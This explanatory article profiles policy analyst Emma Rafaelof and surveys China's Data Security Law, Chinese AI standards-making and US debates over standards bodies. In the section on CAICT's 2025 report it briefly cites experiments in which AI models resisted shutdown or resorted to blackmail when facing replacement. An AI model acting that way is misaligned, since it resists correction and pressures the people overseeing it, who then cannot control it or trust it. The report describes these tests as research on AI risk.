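# Emma Rafaelof on Chinese AI Standards and US–China Technology Policy

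## Who is Emma Rafaelof, and what has she published?

Emma Rafaelof is an American analyst of Chinese technology policy and of the US trade rules that respond to it. Since 2016 she has worked for two industry associations, the Department of Homeland Security, a national laboratory and a commission that advises Congress. Her most relevant public works are an English translation of China's draft Data Security Law, which she produced with five others in 2020, and a 2021 issue brief on US export controls and investment screening, which she wrote alone. Artificial intelligence is not the main subject of either work, but both are part of a wider debate about whose tests and specifications AI products have to meet and which technologies the United States should keep from Chinese buyers.

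### Education and the years at ITI

Rafaelof comes from Boulder, Colorado, and majored in Chinese language and literature, English literature and Asian Studies at the University of Colorado. She later earned a master's degree in Asian Studies at George Washington University. According to her profile at DigiChina, the translation project she contributed to, she managed startups that built language-learning technology, edited video and consulted on web design. She speaks fluent Mandarin and some Japanese.

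Rafaelof began her policy career with an internship at the Office of China Affairs of the US Trade Representative, the agency that negotiates American trade agreements. She worked there on technology policy and intellectual property. Her published biographies don't date the internship, but it came before she joined the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) in 2016. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Emma M. Rafaelof*, the fullest account of her career, lists her at ITI until 2020 as senior manager of policy for Asia, representing more than 75 international companies on cybersecurity, privacy, global standardisation and trade.

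ITI is a trade association that represents its dues-paying members, which are technology companies, to governments. Abroad, these companies chiefly want market access, meaning the chance to sell in a country on terms that do not shut out foreigners. A conference biography of John Neuffer, who once ran ITI's global policy work, describes the job in terms of market access and lists standards among its subjects, along with trade, cybersecurity and privacy. For these companies, a new Chinese security rule is primarily a condition of sale, so ITI has good reason to read Chinese documents early and closely, and equally good reason to object when they favour domestic suppliers.

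### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is an agreed specification for how a product, process or test should work. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

In an invented example, a committee writes a standard for testing a chatbot's output. The tester gives the model 2,000 set questions, trained reviewers check each answer against a fixed list of faults, and the model passes if no more than 40 answers fail. When the committee publishes the standard, nobody has to use it. One company runs the test to reassure its customers, while another ignores it. Then a bank writes into its purchasing contract that any chatbot it buys must pass, so suppliers that want the bank's business have to meet the standard. Later a regulator requires chatbots to pass before they can be offered to the public. Every supplier in the country must then meet the standard, although its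 text has not changed.

China's 2020 draft Data Security Law contained a legal hook of this sort. Article 25, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2020), obliged anyone conducting "data activities" to set up a security management system in line with laws, regulations and "mandatory requirements in national standards". Article 42 allowed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for those who did not. (The phrase about standards is missing from the matching article of the final law.)

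Governments care who sits on the committee because its members pick the 2,000 questions, their language, the list of faults and the pass mark. If the list includes criticism of the government, developers must censor their models to pass. If the questions suit a product that one domestic firm already sells, that firm has an advantage. If other countries adopt the same test, companies that already meet it can sell there with little extra engineering, while their rivals have to rework their products or pay for a second round of testing.

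Certification bodies have begun to prepare for this kind of work. SESEC (2025), a European project that follows standardisation in China, attached slides to its newsletter that list AI testing among the subjects of standards work. According to the slides, the IECEE, an international certification system for electrical equipment, will set up a task force on assessing and certifying AI.

### DigiChina

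DigiChina publishes English translations of Chinese digital policy documents, with commentary. Its editor, Graham Webster, described how it began in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. People at think tanks, consultancies and universities wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to colleagues who could not read them. They worked informally at first, then approached New America, a Washington think tank, which agreed to host the project. DigiChina began publishing in 2017. In June 2019, according to LittleSis' *DigiChina*, New America and Stanford University announced that they would run it together, and it is now based at Stanford.

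DigiChina discloses that most of its money comes from the Ford Foundation. Earlier support came from an initiative on the ethics and governance of AI at Harvard and MIT. The project therefore has no member companies whose interests it must serve, but it does have a point of view. Before the 2020 US election, Webster said he wanted policy to get past "caricatures" such as an AI arms race or "decoupling". He also objected to Washington's habit of treating Chinese technology policy as a secret when so much of it is published.

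DigiChina also relies largely on outside contributors. Webster counted more than 40 contributors, including professors, students and industry analysts, and acknowledged how much the project owed to the employees of other institutions. Rafaelof was one of those employees. Her DigiChina profile lists ITI as her employer, whereas *Samm Sacks*, DigiChina's profile of one of her co-translators, presents Sacks as a fellow at New America. Rafaelof is therefore best described as a DigiChina contributor. Nothing in her biographies suggests that New America ever employed her, and those from her later institutions don't mention DigiChina.

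One translator's industry job probably had little effect on the wording. Six people worked on the translation of the draft law, and DigiChina linked the Chinese original from the same page, so any reader of Chinese can check a doubtful phrase. An industry interest is more likely to affect the choice of what to translate, since some people who work for foreign companies will always volunteer to translate a law that affects those companies, but this law would have been an obvious choice for anyone.

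### The Commission

In 2020 Rafaelof moved to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The draft law was released for comment around the beginning of July that year, so she changed jobs around the time of the translation, but her biographies do not show which came first.

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 and funds it. According to the Commission's web page *Unfinished Business* (2021), its task is to report every year on what trade and economic ties with China mean for US national security, and to recommend laws or administrative action where it sees fit. It holds hearings, commissions outside research and publishes papers by its staff, but it cannot restrict a sale or block an investment.

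Under that mandate, the Commission studies what a sale might do to American security rather than how much a company stands to profit, while ITI considers whether a rule lets its members sell. Readers may find Commission papers quick to see risk because Congress asked the Commission to look for it.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Commission Staff* page from December 2020 lists eighteen full-time professional staff supporting twelve commissioners. Rafaelof was a policy analyst on the Economics and Trade team. She covered technology, export controls, trade policy, sanctions, relations between China and Korea, and Hong Kong, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research. The staff page lists her colleague Kaj Malden as covering China's industrial planning and the governance of its digital economy, and Charles Horne as covering China's technology gap with the United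 States. Rafaelof was therefore one of several people who might have drafted the Commission's publications on Chinese technology in these years.

### From Homeland Security to the chip industry

Rafaelof left the Commission in 2022 and next worked in the policy office of the Department of Homeland Security. She represented the department in reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign investments for national security risk, and by Team Telecom, the group of agencies that does a similar job for foreign involvement in American telecommunications. She had written about CFIUS in 2021, before she handled its cases.

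In February 2024 she became a research analyst at the Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. She worked there on technological competition with China, research security, supply chains and strategic trade controls. Her projects served the State and Energy departments, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emma Rafaelof*.

Rafaelof joined the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) in March 2025 as senior manager of global policy, covering India, the Western Hemisphere, trade policy and export controls. She took on China later. An earlier SIA staff list shows a colleague, Jennifer Meng, in charge of China policy, but the *SIA Team* list with a 2025 copyright line no longer includes Meng and lists "Greater China" first in Rafaelof's portfolio. That list is the most recent evidence of her current post, and no confirmation from 2026 was found. She has also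 been a nonresident fellow of the National Bureau of Asian Research, a policy research institute, since at least 2025.

At the SIA, she again represents companies that sell to China. According to EMSNow's *Rina Pal-Goetzen Joins SIA as Director of Global Policy*, the association represents 99 percent of the US semiconductor industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of chip firms elsewhere. Its president, John Neuffer, who once ran global policy at ITI, called free and open trade "a primary driver of growth and innovation" in the industry in that announcement. In her 2021 brief, she pressed the Commerce Department to move ahead with new export controls. She wrote it for Congress's commission, between two periods of working for industry, so it doesn't represent the SIA's view or prove what she thinks now.

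### What carries her name

Her publications are few, and her share in them varies a good deal. She wrote some alone and is credited on others as one of several people. The Commission published the rest in its own name while she was on the staff, and these are evidence of its views rather than hers.

| Work | Publisher and date | Kind | Her part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unfinished Business: Export Control and Foreign Investment Reforms* | The Commission, 1 June 2021 | Sole-authored | Author of a staff issue brief |
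| English translation of the draft Data Security Law | DigiChina, summer 2020 | Team | First named of six translators |
| English translation of the final Data Security Law | DigiChina, 29 June 2021 | Team | Credited for the 2020 draft on which it builds |
| Hearing on U.S.-China Relations in 2021 | The Commission, September 2021 | Institutional | On the staff; her share unknown |
| 2021 annual report to Congress | The Commission, November 2021 | Institutional | On the staff; her share unknown |

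The issue brief, *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), is the only publication found that she signed alone. It argued that the Commerce Department had failed to finish a list of sensitive new technologies that Congress had ordered in 2018, and that the gap weakened both export controls and the screening of investments. The brief is not purely a personal statement, because staff issue briefs go out under the Commission's letterhead, but the commissioners do not necessarily endorse them. The Commission's web page for the brief summarises the argument without mentioning her, so readers could easily think the commissioners had taken the position themselves.

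The best evidence for who worked on the translations is the credit note at the head of the final law, in the version listed under Rafaelof, Creemers and colleagues (2021), in *Translation*. It lists the translators of the 2020 draft as Rafaelof, Rogier Creemers, Samm Sacks, Katharin Tai, Graham Webster and Kevin Neville. The order is not alphabetical, which may mean that Rafaelof did the largest share, but the note does not explain it. For the 2021 text, Jamie Horsley commented on the draft in detail, Creemers translated the later changes, and Webster compiled the whole, often consulting a rival version from China Law Translate. Because so many people contributed, no sentence of the 2021 text can safely be quoted as Rafaelof's own English.

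The institutional works need the most care in attribution because some are so close to her subjects. Fortnam (2021), in *U.S.-China Commission*, reported that the 2021 annual report called for a White House office to help coordinate enforcement of export controls and for a review of American investment in China. Rafaelof had published on export controls five months earlier and may well have contributed to those recommendations. But the recommendations are the commissioners' own, and there is no public evidence of what she contributed. The same is true of the September hearing, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published as *Hearing on U.S.-China Relations in 2021* (2021).

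No signed work of hers on AI standards has turned up, although she spent four years working on standardisation at ITI. Ding (2018) translated DigiChina's best-known text on the subject, *Translation*, which consists of excerpts from a Chinese government white paper on AI standardisation, and Paul Triolo edited them. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper on AI security has no translator's name at the start, so it cannot be credited to her either. She may have worked on other DigiChina translations, but the Data Security Law is the only one that can be tied to her by name.

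A search for her name found no signed piece for the National Bureau of Asian Research, and none has surfaced from Homeland Security, the Pacific Northwest laboratory or the SIA. This is unsurprising for some of those years, because the law keeps CFIUS filings confidential and an official who works on them has little she could publish.

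## What do the Chinese documents translated at DigiChina say about data, AI and standards?

The only DigiChina text that carries Rafaelof's name is a translation of the 2020 draft Data Security Law. The draft and the law that China passed a year later both regulate the data that developers need to build AI systems, and both give technical standards a role, but neither mentions AI. Another DigiChina translation, of a 2018 white paper on "AI security", deals with AI directly.

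### From draft to law

Officials posted the draft online, deleted it, and reposted it by 3 July 2020 with a later comment deadline. Rafaelof and colleagues worked from a copy of the first posting made by NPC Observer, a website that follows Chinese legislation. The legislature took up a revised text in April 2021 and adopted the law on 10 June, according to NPC Observer's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*. The law took effect on 1 September.

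Creemers, Horsley and Webster revised the 2020 translation, and DigiChina had the final law in English by 29 June. The 2021 translation differs from the earlier one partly because the Chinese text changed and partly because DigiChina improved its English. In Article 2, for instance, the 2020 translation has legal liability "will be investigated", while the 2021 version has "pursued", a stronger verb that DigiChina's introduction to the draft had already used.

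The editors also explained some of their choices in notes. They wrote "data handling" rather than "data processing" because recent Chinese legal usage differs from what "processing" means in other countries' laws. A European privacy lawyer who read "processing" might well assume the definition used in European law.

The main provisions changed as follows.

| Subject | 2020 draft | 2021 law |
|---|---|---|
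| Reach beyond China's borders | Article 2: organisations and people outside the mainland are liable if their data activities harm China's security, the public interest or citizens' rights | Article 2: the same harms, but the test is where the data handling happens, not where the organisation is |
| Grading of data | Article 19: regions and departments draw up catalogs of "important data" | Article 21: a national body coordinates the catalogs, and "core national data" becomes a new, stricter grade |
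| Security review | Article 22: the state reviews data activities that may affect national security, and its decisions are final | Article 24: essentially unchanged |
| Retaliation | Article 24: China may take "corresponding measures" against discriminatory foreign restrictions | Article 26: "reciprocal measures" |
| Foreign law enforcement | Article 33: data holders need permission before they hand over data stored in China | Article 36: the ban also covers foreign courts, and Article 48 adds fines of up to 5 million yuan |
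| Fines for neglecting security duties | Article 42: up to 1 million yuan | Article 45: up to 2 million yuan and possible loss of licences; up to 10 million yuan where core data is involved |

The grading system is the part of the law that matters most to companies, and also the vaguest. Neither version defines "important data", so a company reading the law in 2021 could learn what penalties it faced but not which of its files counted as important. *China Issued the Draft Data Security Law* (2020), a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, defines the term roughly as data whose leak could directly affect national security, the economy, social stability or public health, but those words are not in the draft.

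Article 33 of the draft carried no fine, but the final law added one. A company ordered by a foreign court to hand over data on a Chinese server could then face a penalty in China for obeying or abroad for refusing.

The retaliation article looks broader in the 2020 English translation than in the final law. The translation lists "data, data development and use, or technology", which suggests that any restriction on technology might qualify. The final Chinese text lists data and the technology for developing and using it, followed by an "etc.", which would still cover a good deal of AI.

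DigiChina's 2021 translation also contains a clear mistake in Article 46, which punishes companies that illegally send important data abroad. The Chinese text sets fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan for ordinary cases and 1 million to 10 million yuan for serious ones. The English omits the higher range, so the maximum fine appears to be 1 million yuan instead of 10 million. The 2020 draft had no such article, so the mistake cannot be Rafaelof's.

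### What the law asks of AI developers

A carmaker might train a driving model on video from the streets of Shanghai. Collecting, storing and using the video all count as "data handling" under Article 3. If the transport authorities list detailed road footage as important data, the company must put someone in charge of data security, assess the risks periodically and send the results to the regulator. It must also follow separate rules before giving the footage to its engineers abroad. The same duties would apply if the company only archived the video, but they affect AI developers more than most companies because AI developers need data in bulk and often want to move it between countries.

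The law relies on standards for the details an engineer would need. Article 15 of the draft required government departments to organise companies and universities to help write standards for data security and for technologies that use data. Article 10 committed China to helping write international rules and standards on data security. Both provisions remain in the final law, as Articles 17 and 11 respectively. The 2021 English translation of Article 17 is smoother than the 2020 version but less exact. It refers to "technical and data security standards systems for data development and use", whereas the Chinese separates the technology from the security.

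The draft law referred to mandatory national standards. The final law drops that reference, and its Article 27 instead requires those who handle data over networks to build on the Multi-Level Protection System, which grades networks by sensitivity and has its own national standards. Standards therefore still have influence, but less directly. The final law also directs industry associations to write "group standards" for their members.

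A May 2024 draft standard for generative AI shows how specific such texts can be. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published it, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). Developers must assess each source of training data before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must check the data again after collection and exclude it from training if it exceeds the same limit. Foreign data must be "reasonably matched" with domestic data, and personal information requires the consent of the people concerned. CSET's translators wrote in *Translation Snapshot* (2025) that it was unclear how far Chinese companies would follow the standards in their rush to build new models.

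### The AI Security White Paper

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under China's industry ministry. It published its "AI Security White Paper" in September 2018, according to a report from the Washington think tank CNAS (2019). DigiChina published translated excerpts in February 2019. Tai, Jonkhout and Webster (2019) announced them in *DigiChina Digest*, writing only that "we translate the framework", so credit for the translation belongs to the project as a whole.

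CAICT's team sorted the risks of AI into six categories, which DigiChina's excerpts give as follows:

- **Cybersecurity:** weaknesses and backdoors in networks and machine-learning software, and attacks that use AI.
- **Data security:** biased or tampered training data, and leaks of private information.
- **Algorithmic security:** flawed models and "black boxes" whose decisions nobody can explain.
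- **Information security:** harmful content that AI products produce or spread.
- **Societal security:** unemployment, ethical damage and physical injury.
- **National security:** threats to the military and to the political system, including through public opinion.

Much of this would have been familiar to a Western AI researcher in 2018. The next part of the framework is more surprising, because the team counted the uses of AI for security as part of "AI security". These include spotting malware and financial fraud, but also reviewing online content for censors and monitoring public opinion. The institute saw no contradiction between worrying about biased data and recommending AI as a tool of political control.

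CAICT found gaps in the standards for AI security and wanted research institutes, companies and testing firms to fill them together. The new standards would cover training algorithms and decision models, and would give designers and testers a common reference. For the testing that would follow, CAICT proposed shared libraries of test samples, a set of tools, a panel of experts and a public platform to test and certify products.

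It also called for China to "actively participate" in two joint subcommittees of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC: SC 27, on information security, and SC 42, on AI. The subjects included privacy, responsibility for failures and trustworthy AI. CAICT also wanted China to follow the ethics standards of the engineers' association IEEE closely. It called for countries to avoid an AI arms race, but it also wanted China to seize the "strategic initiative" in international competition.

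DigiChina asked eight experts for their reactions to the CAICT paper. Triolo and Stix, in *Online Symposium*, saw it as part of a competition among Chinese agencies, none of which was clearly in charge of overseeing AI. They expected the lack of independent non-governmental groups in China to make international agreement harder. Justin Sherman, a fellow at New America, took the paper as evidence against the claim that China cares nothing for AI ethics, since it raises concerns about biased data and defective models that democracies share. He added that governments can use some standards as cover for censorship. Elsa Kania of CNAS thought cooperation was possible but warned that the United States and China differed in their priorities and even their concepts. Maarten Van Horenbeeck, another New America fellow, observed that CAICT treated privacy as a matter of leaks and hardly asked whether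 anyone should collect the data at all.

### Safety or security?

Kania's point about concepts begins with the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". In English, engineers usually use "safety" to mean that a system does no unintended harm and "security" to mean that it withstands deliberate attack. For example, a brake that fails on a wet road is a safety problem, while a hacker disabling it is a security problem. Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University argues that the shared word causes trouble in Chinese as well. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, proposes that engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security, without renaming existing laws and standards.

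"Security" was an easy choice for Rafaelof and her co-translators when they translated *anquan* in the Data Security Law, because Article 3 defines data *anquan* as effective protection and lawful use.

The white paper is harder to interpret because DigiChina's translators used "security" almost throughout. They used it even where CAICT's team discussed Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the 2017 Asilomar principles on beneficial AI, and wrote that people had long wondered how to make AI "more secure and ethical". English-speaking researchers would call that subject AI safety. Someone skimming the English for signs that Chinese institutions care about AI safety could miss the passage, and seeing "security" on every page could reinforce a reader's worries about Chinese state power.

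Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, had earlier made the same complaint about DigiChina's translation of China's 2017 national AI plan, published by New America. In a comment on fortyeridania's post *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), he objected that the translators had used "security" every time, and he retranslated the plan's safety section. A year later, Jeffrey Ding used "safety" instead in his excerpts from the AI standardisation white paper, which include a section headed "Safety, Ethics, and Privacy Issues".

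CSET has used both "safety" and "security" in its translations. Its version of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* uses "security" in doubtful cases. For the 2024 generative AI standard, CSET mostly chose "safety" because its translators thought the text was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, although the Chinese authors had supplied an English title with "security" in it. This reasoning is only partly convincing. CSET's own summary describes the standard as aimed primarily at content the Communist Party finds objectionable, and the first items on the standard's list of risks include incitement to overthrow the socialist system. A chatbot's criticism of the Party is neither an accident in the ordinary sense nor the result of hacking. Calling the standard's censorship rules "safety" makes them sound like consumer protection, but "security"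 suggests national defence, which doesn't fit the standard's demand for fewer factual errors.

Ding now writes "safety/security" in his newsletter, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The term is clumsy, but readers can see from it that the Chinese word could be translated either way. Some Chinese institutions also use both words. CAICT and its partners issued a set of company commitments in July 2025, and the official English title, given in Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), uses "Security and Safety" for the one Chinese word.

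### CAICT seven years later

CAICT returned to the subject in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on governing AI *anquan* that it issued in January 2026. The report explains that Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It gives both names in English because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the change would not have shown in Chinese.

CAICT described AI's risks more concretely in 2025 than in 2018, when it wrote about black boxes and defects in general terms. The new report cites experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs of a test where it faced replacement. In CAICT's own tests, language models gave false or unfounded output at least 10 percent of the time, and models that also handle images did so at least 30 percent of the time.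 The report adds emotional dependence on chatbots as a concern. It has no section like the earlier one recommending AI for censorship and opinion monitoring, though CAICT still wants developers to filter what models produce.

Part of the testing programme planned in 2018 now exists. CAICT runs a benchmark, a standard set of tests, with more than 30 other organisations. It draws on over a million items and more than 20 attack methods. Yet the authors concede that the industry has no agreed system and that results from different testers are hard to compare. They also cite ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that came out of SC 42, and complain that developers struggle to put its abstract requirements into practice.

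A separate CAICT report from November 2025 ranks the risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI. CAICT gave loss of control over a very advanced AI "medium-low" priority because it judged the harm very high but the near-term likelihood low.

CAICT was more worried about cyberattacks. It tested 15 open models that write code, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated two of them high risk and nine medium. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Ding found the tests valuable but noted that CAICT had anonymised most of the results, so a buyer could not tell which models to avoid.

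The November report also compared Chinese tests with foreign ones. CAICT found that the methods overlap, but that foreign testers concentrate on extreme risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers mostly check whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values. A model could therefore pass a Chinese test of AI *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", without being checked for the risks that foreign testers associate with either word.

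## How are Chinese AI standards made, and what did the Commission and its critics say about them?

Rafaelof has no known signed article on international standard-setting. ITI and the Commission both took positions on it, but those positions can't be assumed to be hers.

### How China writes an AI standard

Government agencies first decide which standards the country needs. In June 2024, four of them, including the industry ministry and the cyberspace regulator, issued a plan for AI, available in English as CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025). They sorted AI standards into seven groups, ranging from terminology and chips to "safety and governance". By 2026, they wanted China to have more than 50 new national and industry standards and to have helped write at least 20 international ones.

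The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) oversees national standards, and technical committees write them. TC260, the cybersecurity committee, handles the security of generative AI. General AI standards go to SAC/TC28/SC42, which mirrors SC 42, the international AI subcommittee. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which is under the industry ministry, runs the Chinese subcommittee's secretariat. Naomi Wilson, then ITI's senior director for Asia policy, said in her testimony to the Commission, *A 'China Model?'* (2020), that CESI also certifies products against standards it develops.

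A standard starts as a proposal, which becomes a numbered project once officials approve it. A working group drafts the text, the committee invites comments, and the revised version goes through final approval before publication. Companies do much of the drafting. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, for example, are helping to lead a project begun in October 2025 to grade how well businesses use AI.

Mandatory national standards bind everyone, while recommended standards, numbered GB/T, are voluntary. Committees also issue guidance documents, marked GB/Z, in fields that are changing quickly. The mirror committee is using them for the protocols through which AI agents identify and contact one another. Experts at a meeting covered in SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) explained that guidance documents may become recommended or even mandatory standards after a trial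 period.

Wilson told the Commission that Chinese authorities often treat "recommended" standards as mandatory, so the label can mislead foreign companies. Committees had also finished some standards before the underlying regulations were final, which left companies unsure what they had to do. Comment periods were often shorter than the 60 days that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules recommend.

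### From draft to use

TC260 took about eighteen months to write its standard on basic security requirements for generative AI. It released a preliminary draft in October 2023. In February 2024 it issued a technical document that gave developers detailed instructions before any national standard existed. The document listed more than 30 risks, according to CSET (2025). Some of them, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal information, would concern regulators in any country. The document also included guidance on answering questions about China's history and political system, and added a requirement, absent from the October draft, to assess the security of the hardware and software supply chain.

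The committee turned this document into a draft national standard and opened it for comment in May 2024. That draft had the 5 percent limit on "illegal and unhealthy" training data. The final text dates from April 2025, but the public did not see it until two months later.

To apply the standard, a developer has to sample its training data and its model's answers and check the samples against the list of risks. Companies have a reason to do this because Chinese regulators have separate rules for generative AI services, and standards provide the tests for meeting them. The mirror committee wrote three recommended standards for large models, published on 29 December 2025, to support those rules. CESI presents them as a single national benchmark for checking that models comply with the law. A company could in theory ignore a recommended standard, but it would then need another way to convince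 the regulator that its model complies.

Siemens was the only foreign company that helped to draft the first two of the three, SESEC found.

### Two witnesses in 2020

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked experts about Chinese standards for a hearing on 13 March 2020 and held a follow-up roundtable on 27 April. Wilson and J. Ray Bowen of the firm Pointe Bello gave the Commission very different accounts. The statements are in the Commission's *Hearing on a 'China Model?'* (2020).

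Bowen (2020), in *Beijing's Promotion of PRC Technical Standards*, described how the Communist Party directs the promotion of Chinese standards at home and abroad. He cited speeches in which Xi Jinping called standards the "first chess move" of global expansion. Under an official plan for 2018 to 2020, Chinese authorities were to write standards clauses into their diplomatic, trade and technology agreements. Other policies called for civilian standards that would also meet military needs. Bowen warned that Beijing might control a country's access to equipment and services if that country depended on Chinese 5G networks.

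Bowen relied mostly on Chinese plans and speeches, which are much better evidence of what officials wanted than of what they achieved. He did have concrete cases, such as the Mombasa–Nairobi railway, which a Chinese company built to Chinese standards with 90 percent Chinese financing. But he also expected a programme called "China Standard 2035" to appear in early 2020 and help Beijing dictate international standards. According to later research by Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise of the Carnegie Endowment, the programme set off fierce infighting among Chinese officials, who never fully adopted its recommendations.

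Wilson agreed that the Chinese government directed standards more than the American or European governments did, but she thought the system had improved. A 2017 law encouraged industry groups to write their own standards, and a 2019 law promised foreign companies equal participation. In practice, some committees still kept foreigners out of decisions. Others had admitted them only if they joined every part of the work, which could mean reviewing hundreds of pages of Chinese specifications at one meeting.

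China's practice of writing its own versions of international standards had sometimes hurt Chinese companies too. Wilson gave the example of TD-SCDMA, a Chinese standard for 3G phones that was incompatible with global technology and delayed China's move to 4G.

Wilson contradicted Bowen almost directly on international bodies. She argued that Chinese participation had caused "procedural challenges" but had not given China undue influence. Government rewards led Chinese participants to submit weak proposals or split one proposal into several, she said, and committees could deal with this by enforcing their rules. Some working groups had begun to allow each company only one contribution per agenda item. She was more worried that US policy would keep American companies from participating. Her first example was the May 2019 expansion of the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that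 need a licence to receive some or all controlled American goods.

ITI's members sell in China and sit on committees with Chinese firms, so they had a commercial reason to play down the danger. They also knew more than most people in Washington about how the committees worked. Rafaelof probably worked closely with Wilson at ITI, but only Wilson's name is on the testimony.

### The Commission's annual reports

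The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave its own view that December in *The China Model* (2020), a chapter of its annual report. Drawing on both witnesses, the commissioners agreed with Wilson that the rewards for proposals were mostly a nuisance and relied on Bowen for warnings about military uses. Their overall conclusion was much closer to Bowen's. They accused Beijing of placing its nationals in key posts and of pushing standards that served its industrial policy.

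Their best-known case came from 3GPP, the consortium that writes mobile phone standards. Early results in a 5G vote favoured a compromise between proposals from Huawei and the American chip designer Qualcomm. All the Chinese firms then switched to Huawei's proposal. Lenovo's founder faced public anger in China because the company had first voted for Qualcomm's proposal, even though it switched in the final round.

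The commissioners also counted posts and proposals in three international bodies. ISO and the IEC try to reach consensus before they vote. In the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, members vote without first seeking consensus, so diplomatic pressure matters more.

| Body | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | Committee secretariats held, 2020 | 63 | 105 |
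| IEC | Committee secretariats held, 2020 | 11 | 26 |
| ITU | Share of telecommunications technical groups joined | 40% | 5% |
| ITU | Submissions on smart cities, 2017 to early 2020 | 246 | 35 |

A secretariat runs a committee's work, so a country's share of secretariats is a fair measure of its leadership. China's share at ISO had tripled since 2008, but the country still ranked sixth. Its lead in the ITU was far clearer. In 2015 the ITU set up a working group on smart cities over American objections. ISO and the IEC turned down similar Chinese proposals because they thought the technology was immature.

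AI was a minor subject in the chapter. The commissioners named SC 42 as the subcommittee for AI standards but did not discuss what China did there. They also expressed concern about facial recognition standards. Their recommendation was mild compared with their diagnosis. They asked Congress to hold hearings on a new committee of senior officials that would coordinate American standards policy.

In an endnote to the chapter, the Commission cited "Emma Rafaelof et al., trans." as one of its sources on the draft Data Security Law, for a passage about China's claims to authority over data held abroad. The citation credits her as a translator and is not evidence of who wrote the chapter.

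The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2021 Report to Congress* (2021) lists Rafaelof among its staff but does not match names to chapters. That year the Commission discussed standards mainly in relation to data and self-driving vehicles. According to the Commission's *The Chinese Communist Party's Economic and Technological Ambitions* (2021), ISO approved a Chinese proposal in 2018 for a working group on test scenarios for automated driving. The commissioners acknowledged that the group so far seemed to depend on cooperation among experts from many countries. They were more concerned about the ITU, where China led two groups on self-driving vehicles and could promote its standards to developing countries.

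Rafaelof left the Commission in 2022, so that year's annual report would be even weaker evidence of her views.

### The case that Washington had it wrong

The online magazine Responsible Statecraft (2021) objected to the Commission's general tone, calling its warning about the erosion of democratic nations "fatalistic". Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) were more specific, arguing in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* that American policymakers misunderstood how standards bodies work.

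In their account, anyone who wants to force a bad standard on the world must first get it through a committee of rival experts, who may argue over it for years, and then get companies to use it. International standards are generally voluntary, so an industry can ignore one it dislikes. Companies distrust the ITU's procedures, for example, and many have stopped taking part or following its standards.

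Sheehan and Feldgoise also looked for evidence of manipulation in submissions that fifteen private American organisations, mostly industry associations, had sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. One described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more asserted that the problem existed. The researchers admitted that the others might have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an excessive response from Washington. Fifteen submissions are few for a field with hundreds of committees, but standards professionals told Sheehan and Feldgoise much the same thing in private.

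They feared that if the United States cut public funding or tried to exclude Chinese participants, it would do more damage than China. Standards experts they consulted thought a general ban would probably destroy the international system. They wanted Washington to survey participants systematically and help more Americans attend. By one estimate, a company may spend over $300,000 a year to keep a single engineer on these committees.

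This criticism applies better to the Commission's account of the problem than to its proposed solution, because in 2020 the commissioners proposed better coordination and did not call for a ban.

### Participation and adoption

The figures for ISO mostly support Sheehan and Feldgoise. China took part in 668 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2021, up from 465 in 2005, but held only 69 secretariats. That was slightly fewer than in 2016, and China still ranked sixth.

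China is stronger in AI standards than these totals suggest. SESEC reported that more than 100 Chinese experts work in SC 42 and that they lead two of its five working groups, on data and on computational approaches. They have led the writing of six published international standards, on subjects such as data quality, the control of automated systems and how to measure a model's classification performance, and are leading five more. This work gives China influence over the field's vocabulary and methods, but it isn't evidence that China has manipulated the subcommittee, because the other members also had to accept the texts.

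There is much less evidence on adoption, since neither the Commission nor its critics counted the products that follow Chinese-led standards. The two sides agree that the ITU is vulnerable but disagree about how much this matters. It may matter little to a Western company that ignores ITU standards, but the Commission was thinking of developing countries, which take a larger part in the ITU and often buy Chinese equipment. If most of a city's cameras and sensors come from one Chinese supplier, the city is in effect using that supplier's standards, whether or not a standards body has approved them. Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases of such dependence apart from railways, though they said others might have gone unnoticed. They also acknowledged that 5G is an exception to their argument about voluntary standards, because phones and networks have to work together.

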